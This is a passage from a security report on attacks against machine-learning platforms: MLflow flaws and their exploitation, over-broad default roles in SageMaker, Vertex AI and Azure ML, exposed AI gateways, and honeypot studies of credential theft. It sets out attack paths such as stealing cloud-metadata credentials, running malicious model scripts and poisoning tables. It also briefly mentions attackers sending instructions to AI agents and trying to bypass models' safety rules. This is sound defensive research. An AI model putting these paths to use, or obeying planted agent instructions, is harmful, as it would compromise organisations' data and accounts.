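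A default MLflow server does not require a login, so the attacker did not need one. According to Rapid7 (2026), the flaw affects versions from 3.3.0 up to, but not including, 3.15.0, and attackers need valid credentials where MLflow's built-in login is on. The record of the earlier flaw, CVE-2026-2393, also describes it as requiring a login, but outsiders could presumably have exploited it on any server without one.

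MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-64849, lists 3.15.0 as the fixed version. MLflow now checks the address of the machine it has connected to before sending anything. This check stops both methods, because a redirect opens a new connection and a second name lookup takes effect when the server connects.

Companies could also have protected the credentials by requiring the stricter version of AWS's metadata service, which makes a program request a session token first. A redirected webhook message cannot request a token, so this attack would not have obtained credentials from a machine with the older version turned off.

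### What the credentials could open

The stolen credentials give an attacker the tracking server's permissions, which can be broad. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* notes that an MLflow server holds credentials for file storage and a database, and often for the machines that train and serve models.

At the insurer, the tracking server fetches model files for every team. If it does so under its service identity, an outsider with that identity's credentials could copy the fraud, pricing and cancellation models without logging in to MLflow. The server also saves new models, so the outsider could replace the existing ones too. The claims documents and customer records would be safe unless an administrator had given the server access to the rest of the data lake, perhaps to resolve an error. If the server used a fixed storage key instead of its service identity, the outsider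 could not get that key from the metadata service.

In Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026), Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode describes a worst case in which the attacker uses the MLflow server's credentials to explore the company's cloud account and reach data, secrets and other workloads. Mueller says this depends on the permissions those credentials carry. If the server could read and write only one storage folder, the attacker could still reach the models in that folder but could get no further with the credentials alone.

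### From first report to first attack

According to SecureLayer7, a researcher reported the redirect flaw on 12 June 2026, and another found it independently on 26 June. GitHub reserved a CVE number on 20 July. Cyber Daily dates the public disclosure to 2 August and the CVE to 17 August, the day GitHub published the record.

Attacks began within hours of the CVE's appearance, according to the security company watchTowr, cited in Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. On 19 August, CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue and urged US federal agencies to patch within two weeks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) confirms the date.

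A company that waited for a CVE would have lost the first 15 days after the disclosure and had almost no time left to act. Companies often wait because the software they use to find vulnerable systems commonly relies on CVE records.

WatchTowr's evidence comes from decoy servers that record what attackers do. Its specialist Yordan Ganchev told Cyber Daily that attackers were trying to extract credentials and secrets from cloud-hosted MLflow systems. This is good evidence that attackers understood the flaw and wanted cloud credentials, but it does not establish that they obtained any from a real company. Neither Arghire nor Cyber Daily names a victim.

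### A login that covered part of the server

Turning on MLflow's login would have kept outsiders without credentials away from the webhooks. But the login had flaws of its own in 2026.

The most heavily documented flaw is CVE-2026-2652 in MLflow, which combines an older and a newer web framework. The login check didn't cover some of MLflow's newer functions, and the server let a request through if it found no rule for the function. An outsider could list, submit and cancel jobs on the server and read their results. CrowdSec considers this worse than having no login, since an administrator who sees a login prompt will reasonably assume that the server is protected.

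The outsider could also add false traces, which are records of what an AI application did. Teams use traces to judge whether an application works properly, so forged ones could make a bad system look good, or the reverse, without changes to the model or its training data.

A related flaw, CVE-2026-0545, could let an outsider run code through the same unprotected job functions if an administrator had enabled jobs and approved at least one kind of job. CVE-2026-2614 could let an outsider read files from the server. MLflow normally checks the location a user gives for a model's files, but it skipped the check if the user labelled the entry as a prompt.

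CVE-2026-2635 is a simpler flaw in which MLflow's login came with a default administrator password. According to *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory from Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and discloses software flaws, a researcher reported this to MLflow on 14 October 2025. Zero Day Initiative published the advisory on 19 February 2026, updated it on 20 October 2026 and lists 3.16.1 as the version with the fix. CrowdSec had earlier reported that MLflow patched the flaw around the same time as the others. A company that believed this, upgraded to 3.15.0 in August and kept the default password would still have been open to anyone who knew the password.

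| Flaw | Who could use it | What it allowed | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2393 | A logged-in user | Sending requests from the server to internal systems | 3.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-64849 | Anyone who could reach a server with no login | Reading replies from internal systems, including cloud credentials | 3.15.0 |
| CVE-2026-2652 | Anyone who could reach certain servers with the login on | Submitting jobs, reading results and forging traces | 3.10.0, or 3.11.0 according to GitHub's more cautious advisory |
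| CVE-2026-2635 | Anyone who knew the default password, if nobody had changed it | Acting as administrator | 3.16.1 |

One flaw can also defeat the workaround for another. For companies that can't upgrade immediately, SecureLayer7 suggests either blocking outsiders from the server at the network level or turning on the login, which restricts webhooks to administrators. But on a server with the default password, an attacker could log in as the administrator and use the webhooks anyway. Blocking access at the network level would have kept outsiders from reaching any of the four flaws.

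Blocking access from the internet does not fully protect an MLflow tracking server. GitLab lists a flaw, present up to version 3.4.0, that could let a malicious website reach a blocked server through the browser of an employee who visited the site. The website could then read, change or delete experiments.

### Attacks on the missing login

Recorded attacks on CVE-2026-2652 took much longer to appear than those on the webhook flaw. MLflow's developers fixed the flaw on 18 February and released the fix two days later. The CVE appeared on 15 May, and CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from its users' systems, recorded the first attempt on 20 July. CrowdSec had only started looking for this attack on 24 June, so it would have missed any earlier attempts.

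Over 17 days, CrowdSec logged 352 attempts from 129 internet addresses, an average of about 21 a day. The busiest day was the last, with 67 attempts. These are small numbers for the internet, and CrowdSec classes the activity as limited. One attacker can use many addresses, and the figures do not show how many attempts succeeded.

CrowdSec links 79% of the attempts to taking over machines, 17% to preparing for ransomware and 5% to stealing data. It concludes that attackers want the machines, not the models. If that is right, IBM's testers gave too much weight to model theft and too little to computing power when they listed attackers' motives. But CrowdSec's classification may be unreliable, because the publicly known attack is a single request for the server's list of jobs, which looks the same whether the sender plans to mine cryptocurrency or copy a model. Even an attacker who wants only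 the machine gains access to any models and data it can reach.

By CrowdSec's figures, about a third of the organisations that attackers targeted were small offices. CrowdSec takes this as a sign that MLflow was running on a machine somebody had set up for one project. A small company like this may have nobody who follows MLflow's security notices.

### Repeated mistakes and missing numbers

GitLab lists 17 MLflow advisories for 2026 up to late June, before the redirect flaw became public. Several describe mistakes that the Kubeflow auditors also found. In three, MLflow failed to check a file's path properly, so an attacker could make it write or handle files outside the intended folder, much as in KServe's downloader.

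Three more advisories concern unchecked text inserted into a command. In one, the text came from the model artefact's list of software dependencies. Anyone who deployed a malicious model with a certain setting ran the attacker's commands, even if the weights were stored in Safetensors. Another advisory concerns temporary folders that other users of the same machine could write to. Those users could alter a model after MLflow downloaded it but before it loaded, while the copy in the artefact store still matched its fingerprint.

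Audits are most useful for preparing for flaws that nobody has found yet. A company can't patch those, but the flaws already found show that MLOps platforms tend to fail in how they handle file paths, web addresses and login rules. The company can then limit what the server can reach before the next flaw appears.

The number of reported flaws is a poor guide to a platform's safety. JFrog counted 38 critical and high-severity CVEs in MLflow over two years, far more than in Jenkins, an older system for building and releasing software. It attributes the difference to the youth of MLOps platforms and to developers who know more about AI than about security. That may be right, but researchers also had a reason to look harder at MLflow. Huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software, handled the reports of both CVE-2026-2393 and CVE-2026-2652. A less popular platform with no CVEs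 may have just as many flaws if nobody has been paid to look for them.

An auditor also can't tell from the code how many companies are at risk. Arghire puts MLflow's downloads at more than 60 million a month, but one company's automated systems may download the same package thousands of times, and many copies run on a laptop or a private network. Mueller also warns against estimating exposure from downloads, because MLflow is used in research and development environments as well as in production, and companies often don't have all of these systems in their inventories. A company with an incomplete inventory can't tell whether the August attacks reached it, because it doesn't know which servers' logs to check.

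## Research on managed cloud services and their default permissions

On a managed service such as SageMaker, Vertex AI or Azure Machine Learning, the cloud provider runs most of the software and patches it, sometimes without telling customers, whereas a company that runs its own MLflow server has to install each patch itself. Outsiders can't audit most of the provider's code, so researchers test these services from ordinary customer accounts by giving themselves a few permissions and seeing what else they can reach.

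### Shared responsibility

Cloud providers and their customers divide security work under an arrangement called shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, machines and software behind the service, and isolates customers from one another. The customer decides who can log in and what each user and service identity can do.

A cloud provider has failed if one customer can read another's data, but providers usually regard it as the customer's problem when an employee or intruder can reach too much within a single company. Microsoft (2023) took this view of a report about Azure Functions, its service for running small programs. It found no security issue and noted that customers can grant overly broad permissions, which somebody may then abuse.

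Default settings make the division of responsibility between cloud provider and customer less clear, because the customer may not have chosen the permissions. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* says customers must grant SageMaker the permissions it needs. But SageMaker can create the role itself during set-up, with permissions that Amazon wrote, and the customer is then responsible for that role even if nobody at the company has read it.

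### SageMaker's default role and the data lake

SageMaker offers a quick set-up for single users and a longer one for organisations. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* describes how the quick set-up created a role that could list, read and write files in every storage location in the AWS account. Notebooks ran under this role by default. SageMaker also attached the standard Amazon policy to the role, but that policy's storage limits did not restrict the broader permissions.

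If the insurer had used the quick set-up and kept its data lake in the same account, anyone who could run code in the fraud team's notebook could have read all 10 TB and written to the whole lake, even if no administrator had added a permission to fix an error. With that access, an intruder could have poisoned the training tables and replaced other teams' models.

Aqua Security's researchers got code into SageMaker without a stolen login by preparing a malicious model of the kind that users import from Hugging Face. Such a model can come with a script, which SageMaker runs when it loads the model. Hugging Face's software has a setting to refuse code supplied with a model, but the setting did not block this script because SageMaker ran it separately. The script had all the permissions of the default role.

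The researchers used those permissions to reach AWS Glue, a service for preparing data and moving it between stores. Glue keeps its job scripts in ordinary storage, where SageMaker's role could edit them. In the test, the model's code altered the contents of every Glue script location in the account so that the next Glue job to run would leak its credentials.

Glue's default role also had full access to storage. Aqua Security describes how an intruder could use that access to take control of the account. Administrators often create cloud resources from templates, which are also kept in storage. An intruder who changed a template just before an administrator used it could add a new role with administrative rights. This works only if the person using the template is allowed to manage roles. Aqua Security considers the Glue stage more realistic for an insider or somebody already in the account.

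All these steps depend on AWS services running code from storage without verifying it. Limiting SageMaker's role to the fraud project's files would have stopped the attack before it reached Glue, although the malicious script would still have run. Checking the model before deploying it could have prevented the script from running.

SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* tested what else a notebook could do under the default role. It could download other SageMaker teams' files and read records of how the company had built its cloud systems. It could also find tables managed by Glue, locate their files and replace them. The researchers deleted a table of live predictions and wrote a false one with the same structure. A system that used the table would have picked up the false figures immediately, even though no model had been changed.

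The quick set-up also gave the notebook a connection to the internet, which makes it easier to send stolen files out. A company can instead run its notebooks on a private network with restricted outgoing traffic.

### What AWS changed

AWS told Aqua Security that SageMaker, Glue and EMR (another data-processing service) were "operating as expected". It also narrowed the default roles. SageMaker's quick set-up now limits its role to the storage created during set-up, and AWS told affected customers by email to restrict their existing roles.

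AWS explains in its documentation that the standard SageMaker policy is fairly broad so that customers can do anything they want in SageMaker. This helps new users, who may not know how to fix a job that fails because it lacks a permission. But AWS kept the quick set-up after narrowing the permissions of its role, so the service evidently did not need access to all of the account's storage to work.

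According to SentinelOne, the change covers only new roles, and existing roles keep their broad permissions until the customer edits them. AWS presumably could not have narrowed those roles itself without breaking some customers' jobs. A company may still have notebooks with access to its entire data lake if it ignored the email or if the email went to an employee who had left.

One old role can also undermine the restrictions on newer ones. According to AWS, the standard policy lets its holder pass any role in the account to SageMaker, and all SageMaker roles contain the same rule allowing the service to use them. An intruder in a new, restricted notebook could therefore start a training job under the old role and use it to read the lake. To prevent this, the insurer would have to narrow the old role's permissions, delete the role, or limit which roles its notebooks can pass to SageMaker.

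The standard policy has other effects that the change to storage permissions did not remove:

- A notebook can still list the files in any storage location, though it can open only those covered by the policy. File names alone may tell an intruder what the company holds.
- A notebook can list every secret in the account's secrets manager and read those with a SageMaker name or label. SentinelOne used this to obtain another team's API key and a set of database credentials.
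- In SentinelOne's test account, the role could add a new user to the IT administrators' group of a separate application.

The standard policy's access to secrets complicates one of the insurer's repairs. If the insurer moved the model registry's password into a secrets manager and labelled it for SageMaker, every notebook under that policy could read the password.

Third-party software can also create broad default permissions on AWS. Aqua Security found that Ray, a system for distributing computing work, created a hard-coded AWS role with full access to storage. Ray's developers had not replied to Aqua when it published its findings. A customer who followed AWS's new advice on SageMaker could still acquire a similar role by installing Ray.

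### Google's service agents

Google Cloud services act on a customer's resources through identities called service agents, which Google Cloud creates and customers rarely deal with directly. Three groups of findings on Vertex AI show how a user with few permissions could use a service agent's much broader permissions.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *ModeLeak* in 2024. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) studied Vertex AI in *Double Agent*, written for XM Cyber, which sells software for tracing attack paths. Unit 42 returned to the subject in 2026 with *Double Agents*.

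| Feature of Vertex AI | Access at the start | Identity gained | What it could reach | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom training jobs (Unit 42, 2024) | Permission to create a job | Service agent for custom code | All storage and BigQuery tables in the project | Fixed |
| Model serving (Unit 42, 2024) | A malicious model that somebody deploys | Identity that serves models | All models deployed in the project | Fixed |
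| Ray clusters (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) | Read-only viewer role | Service agent for custom code | Reading and writing storage and BigQuery | "Working as intended" |
| AI agents (both teams, 2026) | Permission to deploy or update an agent | Service agent for AI agents | Reading all storage in the project, plus chats and memories | Changed documentation and deployment process; advises customers to supply their own identity |

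BigQuery is Google's service for storing and querying large tables, so access to it and to all of a project's storage can amount to access to the data lake. In Unit 42's first attack, the researchers needed only permission to start a training job. The job ran as the service agent, and their code requested the agent's credentials from the metadata service.

The attack through model serving gave access to more than a user could normally export. When a customer adapts one of Google's language models, the training produces an adapter, a file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Vertex AI's console did not let users export the adapted models, but the serving identity could read the storage where Google kept the adapters. Unit 42 copied them, again needing only read permissions.

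Separating test projects from production would have limited both attacks, because the permissions applied only within a project. Unit 42 also recommends letting very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones, because an employee with permission to deploy one test model could have copied every deployed model.

Google fixed the two routes that Unit 42 reported in 2024, but Shparaga and Hasson found another way to reach the same service agent for custom code. The viewer role is supposed to let users look at resources without changing them, but on a Ray cluster it also gave them a link to a command shell with full control of the cluster's main machine. From that shell, they could obtain the service agent's token, which let them write to storage and BigQuery.

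Google told the researchers that the service was working as intended. It sent their report to the product team to decide whether to change the service, and the default was still in place when the researchers published in January 2026. A training service needs an identity that can read training data, and Google can't know in advance which data a customer will use. That explains why the service agent has broad permissions, but not why a viewer should be able to use them. An administrator who gave an auditor the viewer role would reasonably expect that the auditor couldn't alter the company's tables.

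One restriction did prevent the researchers from obtaining tokens for other identities. The service agent had permission to obtain them, but its own token was valid only for certain Google services. Two viewing permissions expose the link, and companies with Ray clusters can remove them from anyone who does not need the cluster.

Google advises customers who deploy AI agents to replace the default service agent with their own service account, which they can restrict to the files the agent needs. Unit 42 confirms that Google has documented the default identities and changed the process Unit 42 used to deploy its malicious agent. But customers who keep the default still have to read the documentation to learn what that identity can access.

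### Azure's logs and its storage boundary

Nitesh Surana found a flaw in Azure Machine Learning that was more clearly the provider's mistake. Azure used a storage key to connect each notebook machine to the workspace's shared files. *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service* reports that Surana found this key in plain text in two of the machine's logs and, after Microsoft fixed those, in two configuration files. He also found the machine owner's access token in a web traffic log.

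Microsoft's *CVE-2023-23382 Azure Machine Learning Compute Instance Information Disclosure Vulnerability* confirms that an attacker needed a login and permission to read the logs, but not administrative rights. The attacker could use the key to open the workspace's storage, which holds notebooks, scripts, datasets and models. The token, which lasted about 90 minutes on average, let the attacker act as the machine's owner.

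Surana checked the fix and found that both credentials had been removed from the files. Microsoft told customers in its advisory that they had to act, and listed the software version that contained the fix. But a Microsoft spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Trend Micro discloses 'silent threat' flaws in Azure ML* (2023) that customers did not need to act. The spokesperson was commenting on several flaws, six months after this fix, so the two statements may not refer to the same situation. A customer with an old notebook machine would still have had good reason to check its version.

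Surana and Fiser, in *You Can't See Me*, describe a related flaw that was harder for customers to fix. Each notebook machine held a certificate and private key that Microsoft's software used to request the storage key and tokens for the machine's service identity. Anyone who copied them could make the same requests from outside Azure. Changing the storage key did not help, because the thief could request the new one. The researchers found no way to revoke the certificate except by deleting the machine.

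In April 2023, Trend Micro reported that a certificate from a Microsoft cloud machine also worked outside that machine and could give access to a company's models and training data for up to two years. Microsoft rated the problem low severity and asked the researchers to withhold the details. By January 2024, it had stopped the certificate from working outside the machine. The rating seems low given how long the access could last, although an attacker had to control the machine first.

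By default, anyone on the internet with a stolen storage key could use it. Restricting the storage account to a private network would have made the key much less useful. Microsoft says a company can also turn off storage keys when it creates a workspace, but Microsoft requires them to be on to create a notebook machine.

Microsoft closed several of Trend Micro's other reports as "by design", and did the same with Orca Security's in 2025. Orca Security started with a user who could read and write the workspace's storage but had no rights in Azure Machine Learning. That user edited a script that Azure ran as a step in a scheduled job. On the next run, the altered script retrieved a secret from the workspace's vault.

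Microsoft's reason is consistent with its warning to administrators about the storage account. It treats the storage account and the workspace as a single security boundary, so an administrator who lets a user edit the stored files has already given that user access to the workspace.

Orca Security got past the workspace boundary in two ways. When the machine had a service identity with access to a vault outside the workspace, the altered script could read that vault too. The researchers then used a different machine that could also act as the employee who created it. That employee owned the Azure subscription, which holds all of a company's resources under one bill, and the script made the low-privileged user an owner as well.

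Microsoft's reason is reasonably convincing for the vault, because the customer had deliberately given the machine's identity access to it. It is much weaker for the subscription, because the machine could act as the person who created it through a single sign-on setting that Azure turned on by default. An administrator who gave a contractor access to some files had little reason to expect that this could make the contractor an owner of the whole subscription. Microsoft clarified its documentation only after Orca Security's report.

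With the snapshots Microsoft introduced, editing a script no longer changes existing or scheduled jobs. Orca Security considers this essentially a fix but still recommends restricting who can write to the storage, because altered code could enter a job that somebody updates or registers later. Snapshots would presumably not protect an employee who runs a notebook that an intruder has edited, as in NetSPI's attack. Microsoft also told Orca Security that a future version would turn single sign-on off by default.

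### Crossing from one customer to another

In the cases above, the intruder either had some access to the company's own account or persuaded an employee to deploy a malicious model. Two other studies found ways to reach a company from an unrelated account.

Wiz's *SAPwned* (2024) concerns SAP AI Core, a service that customers of the business software company SAP use to train and run models. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, began as ordinary customers with basic permissions. The service is designed to run customers' code, so they could run their own without exploiting a flaw. A network filter was supposed to keep that code away from SAP's internal systems, but SAP had failed to block a setting that exempted the researchers' program from the filter.

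Wiz found several internal systems that did not require a login. They included file stores containing training data and code, with a folder for each customer, and a deployment tool that accepted instructions from anyone on the network. The researchers used the tool to make themselves administrators of the cluster. An attacker with that access could have stolen or altered other customers' models and datasets.

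The attacker could also have read the keys that customers had given SAP for their own cloud accounts and data lakes. Wiz confirmed this with the keys for its own test account. An attacker who broke into SAP could therefore have gone on to break into a customer's AWS account, even if the customer had set it up correctly.

Wiz reported the flaws in January 2024. SAP fixed the first flaw in February, Wiz got around the fix 12 days later, and SAP had repaired everything by 15 May. Wiz believed that requiring logins on the internal systems would have reduced the attack to a minor incident. Customers could not have prevented it, but they could have limited their losses by giving SAP access keys that worked only for the data the project used.

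The second study, Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* (2026), found a flaw in the software that data scientists install to work with Vertex AI. Before registering a model, this software uploads the model's files to temporary storage. If the user did not choose a location, the software built a name from the customer's project ID and region. Storage location names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the project ID could create that location first in their own account. The software checked that the location existed but not who owned it.

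The customer's model then went to the attacker. Google's service collected the file about 2.5 seconds later, but a Unit 42 program had already replaced it automatically, in about 1.5 seconds. The replacement was a pickle file that ran the researchers' code when the customer deployed the model.

That code ran under the same serving identity as in Unit 42's 2024 research, and could again read models from the customer's other deployments. It could also list the company's BigQuery tables, though Unit 42 does not report reading their contents. Google's fixes, completed on 15 April 2026, added a random part to the storage name and a check of who owns the storage. They blocked this method of attack but did not change what the serving identity could read.

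The flaw was in Google's software, but customers still using version 1.139.0 or 1.140.0 need to upgrade to 1.148.0 or later themselves, because the software runs on their machines. The attack would also have failed if a customer had chosen a storage location explicitly or had used the default location before the attacker claimed it.

### Whether attackers used these flaws

None of these studies identifies a victim. Microsoft's advisory lists Surana's flaw as not exploited, and Wiz reports that no customer data was compromised at SAP. According to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026), Unit 42 saw no attacks using the upload flaw.

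Misuse of a cloud service's permissions can be hard to detect in logs. Surana and Fiser compared the sign-in records of a legitimate request with those of a request they made from outside Azure, and found that the records were almost identical and contained no IP address. SentinelOne similarly warns that reading storage or listing secrets can pass for normal activity when the role permits it. A provider may be able to search its own systems for the unusual steps in the SAP attack, but a notebook that reads more of a data lake than it should leaves the same traces as one in normal use.

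The researchers attacked accounts they had set up themselves. Orca Security's most serious result required a machine created by the subscription's owner, and the template attack on AWS required an administrator to deploy a template at the right time. It is unknown how many companies meet these conditions. AWS emailed the owners of accounts with the broad default roles, so it must have had a list of them, but Aqua Security doesn't report how many there were.

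Most of these researchers work for companies that sell tools for finding excessive permissions, so they have a commercial reason to publish the longest attack path they can find. The paths are well supported, because AWS, Google, Microsoft and SAP all changed something in response. Attackers may still have little use for them. A criminal who steals the login of a data scientist with access to the whole lake, as IBM's testers did with ordinary phishing, can copy the data without using a service identity.

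## Internet scans and decoy servers

Internet scans and surveys give some idea of how many companies have weaknesses like these. Shodan and Censys contact addresses across the internet and record which software answers, while cloud security companies count risky settings in the accounts they monitor. The owner of a decoy server can record every visitor and treat most as suspicious, because nobody has a business reason to use it.

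### Gateways that accepted the example key

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway whose set-up guide contains an example administrator key that customers are supposed to replace. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), Wiz found 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways through Shodan in February 2026, and 294 of them accepted the example key. On 191 of these, nobody had set a key, so the gateway would have accepted anything. The other 103 still had the key from the guide.

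If the insurer's gateway had been one of the 294, an outsider could have read the claimants' letters and used language models at the insurer's expense.

In its tests, Wiz also used the administrator key to obtain cloud credentials from the metadata service, because LiteLLM lets an administrator forward requests to any address. AWS's stricter version of that service would have stopped the attack on MLflow's webhooks but did not stop this one, because LiteLLM can pass on the extra details that the stricter version requires. The Hacker News found no report of attackers doing this to a real company. LiteLLM's developers treat administrators as trusted, so there is no CVE or fix, but replacing the example key keeps outsiders from using this attack.

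Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 LiteLLM servers, nearly 28 times as many as six months earlier. Wiz believes that most of them were decoys or test systems, so it has no current figure for real exposure. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reported in September that nearly one in ten public gateways still accepted the key, but that figure came from a scan done seven months earlier.

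The February count may include decoys too. Some of the LiteLLM decoys that Wiz describes in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* used the example key, and they would have been hard for a scanner to distinguish from a real gateway whose owner had carelessly kept that key.

### Counts of other exposed software

In October 2026, Censys (2026) announced that exposed AI software had grown by 63% in nine months. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a rise from 164,088 addresses in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. The total covers 44 products, but n8n alone accounts for 43% of it. Companies use n8n to automate tasks and connect AI agents to other services. It is not an MLOps platform, but it stores credentials for the services it connects. Of the n8n servers that revealed their version, 76% ran a version with at least one known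 critical flaw.

A preview of the same report gave different totals. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Censys counted 183,000 addresses in October 2025 and more than 294,000 in early 2026. The final report's October figure is about a tenth lower, and its July figure is lower than the preview's early 2026 figure. Censys may have removed some products or false matches before publishing the final report. Both versions show growth of just over 60%, but over a few months in the preview and nine months in the final report.

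Counts of exposed Ray servers disagree much more. Oligo Security reported more than 230,000 in November 2025, up from a few thousand when it uncovered attacks on Ray servers in 2024. That exceeds the total Censys found a month earlier for 44 AI products combined. Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining*, which covers the same wave of attacks, reports just over 5,000. The scans probably counted different things, and the larger total may include decoys or several addresses for one group of machines.

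*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), a study of 320,012 public endpoints, lists 24,531 results for Jupyter, the notebook software, and 365 for Ray Serve, the part of Ray that serves models. Many services in the study refused access or required a login, so a notebook server that answered a scan was not necessarily open to strangers.

Nobody seems to have published a count of exposed MLflow servers, even after the attacks of August 2026. CrowdSec implies there are few, explaining that its "limited exploitation" label reflects the number of exposed servers, not the danger to each one.

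The length of a scan also affects the total. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites two counts of exposed servers for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. Shodan showed nearly 20,000 at one time, while another research team counted 152,137 over 362 days. A cloud machine can get a new address when it restarts, so a year-long count may include the same machine many times.

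### Surveys of cloud settings

Wiz reports that 90% of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software, 81% use managed AI services and 63% host AI models themselves. These are presumably its customers' environments, which may not resemble those of companies that buy no cloud security software. The percentages also don't measure how well companies protect their AI software, since an environment with one well-protected server counts towards the 90%.

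Verma and Bharti, in *AI in the Crosshairs*, cite a 2024 report that 82% of organisations using SageMaker had at least one notebook exposed to the internet. They use the figure to introduce an attack in which a developer installs a malicious extension and the notebook then connects out to the attacker. That attack needs a notebook with internet access, which SageMaker's quick set-up provides, but the attacker does not need to reach the notebook from outside. "Exposed" may therefore mean only that the notebooks could connect to the internet, not that strangers could open them.

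Counting organisations with "at least one" exposed notebook also makes the problem look more common in large companies. If each notebook had a one in ten chance of being exposed, a company with 20 notebooks would have an 88% chance of having at least one exposed notebook. The count could be the same whether each affected company had a few careless settings or widespread exposure.

No newer survey of notebook settings seems to have replaced this one. The insurer would find it more useful to know how often a notebook's service identity can read the whole data lake. Cloud security vendors could work this out from their customers' permissions, but none appears to have published the figure.

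An internet scan covers everyone's public servers but misses private ones, which an intruder with a stolen login may still reach. A vendor's survey includes private systems, but only those of the vendor's customers.

### What most visitors asked

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October 2026. They imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and vLLM (another program for serving language models) and seemed to let anyone use or manage the models. The first malicious request came within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses.

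Elzer and her colleagues ran four Ollama decoys for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Two were in a commercial cloud and two were on a university network. Together, the four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

| Kind of request | Share at Vectoral's decoys | Share at Elzer and colleagues' decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the server was and which models it had | 76.5% | 79.4% |
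| Using a model, including attempts to bypass its safety rules | 7.6% | 19.3% |
| Managing or altering models | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Looking for secrets or agents' tools, or attacking other software | 15.3% | Not counted separately |

Most of this traffic was harmless in itself, and some of it came from researchers. For *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) spent eight weeks running a decoy that imitated MLflow, Jupyter and a dozen other services. A substantial share of the 2,342 addresses that contacted it belonged to recognised scanning services. These scans inflate the traffic that decoys record. Server counts from internet scans are also inflated, because they include decoys.

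A few busy addresses can also dominate the request totals. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single Ollama decoy, more than a fifth of all requests in that study. At Vectoral's decoys, one client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times. The number of addresses is a better guide to how many people are interested than the number of requests, though one person can rent many addresses.

### Credentials first

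Across the studies, visitors who did more than look were most often seeking credentials. At Vectoral's decoys, 1,362 addresses searched for files that might contain passwords or cloud keys, about twice as many as tried to use a model.

The cloud security company Sysdig ran decoy servers that imitated Marimo, a Python notebook used by data scientists. A flaw disclosed in April 2026 let anyone who could reach a Marimo server open a command terminal on it without logging in. CipherWatch's *Marimo AI Notebook RCE CVE-2026-39987 Exploited at Scale* reports that the first attack on Sysdig's decoys came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the disclosure, before anyone had released code for exploiting the flaw. Sysdig recorded 662 attack events between 11 and 14 April.

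Attackers needed less than three minutes to collect cloud credentials, configuration files and login keys for other machines. They often installed malware to keep control of the server. At the insurer, they would have gained the notebook's access to the whole data lake. Marimo's developers added the missing login check in version 0.23.0. Keeping the notebook off the public internet would also have stopped these attackers.

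Hammouchi and Lenzini captured a program built to collect credentials from many kinds of system. It reached their decoy LiteLLM gateway in 601 requests from three IP addresses. The program exploited a LiteLLM function that tests the connection to an outside tool by running whatever program the request names. On a real gateway, it would have looked for about 80 settings that commonly hold keys, obtained the machine's cloud credentials and used them to open the company's secrets managers. A second version, with Azure support, appeared three days after the first.

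The program would have sent its findings back inside the gateway's normal reply, so a company that watched only for connections to unfamiliar outside servers would have missed the theft. None of the program's stages looked for model files or datasets.

Canary credentials are fake keys that alert their owner when somebody tries to use them, which shows what thieves do after taking them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (2026), by a researcher who writes as hrbrmstr, describes leaving canary AWS credentials in files on a small group of decoys. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of them. Within ten seconds, it was trying them on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using language models, with requests to the cheapest model Amazon sells. All 19 attempts failed because the credentials carried no useful permissions.

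A machine in Brussels repeated the pattern on 3 September, again ten seconds after the theft. Replacing keys every night would have been far too slow to stop these attacks. By 3 September, thieves had taken 52 sets of credentials in six days. The machines that tried Bedrock pretended to be AI companies' web crawlers, a disguise that GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* also reports.

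According to hrbrmstr, the thief may have been testing the keys before selling them, trying to use a model for free, or checking what else the keys gave access to. At least one other thief in the study ignored Bedrock and checked whether the credentials could be used to send emails and text messages.

OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* describes a similar result from a decoy that offered tools to AI agents between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 24 exploited it, and 19 of those 24 looked for credentials. Attackers later tried three of the stolen credentials on a live AWS account, twice to call language models.

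### Computing power and free use of models

Wiz's 90-day study covered decoys for LiteLLM, Ollama, ChromaDB (a database used by AI applications), and several tools for building AI agents, including Flowise and Langflow. Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners on some of the decoys. They got into LiteLLM through the same kind of connection test that Hammouchi and Lenzini saw attackers use. On other decoys, they sent instructions to an AI agent and waited for a signal that it had run their command.

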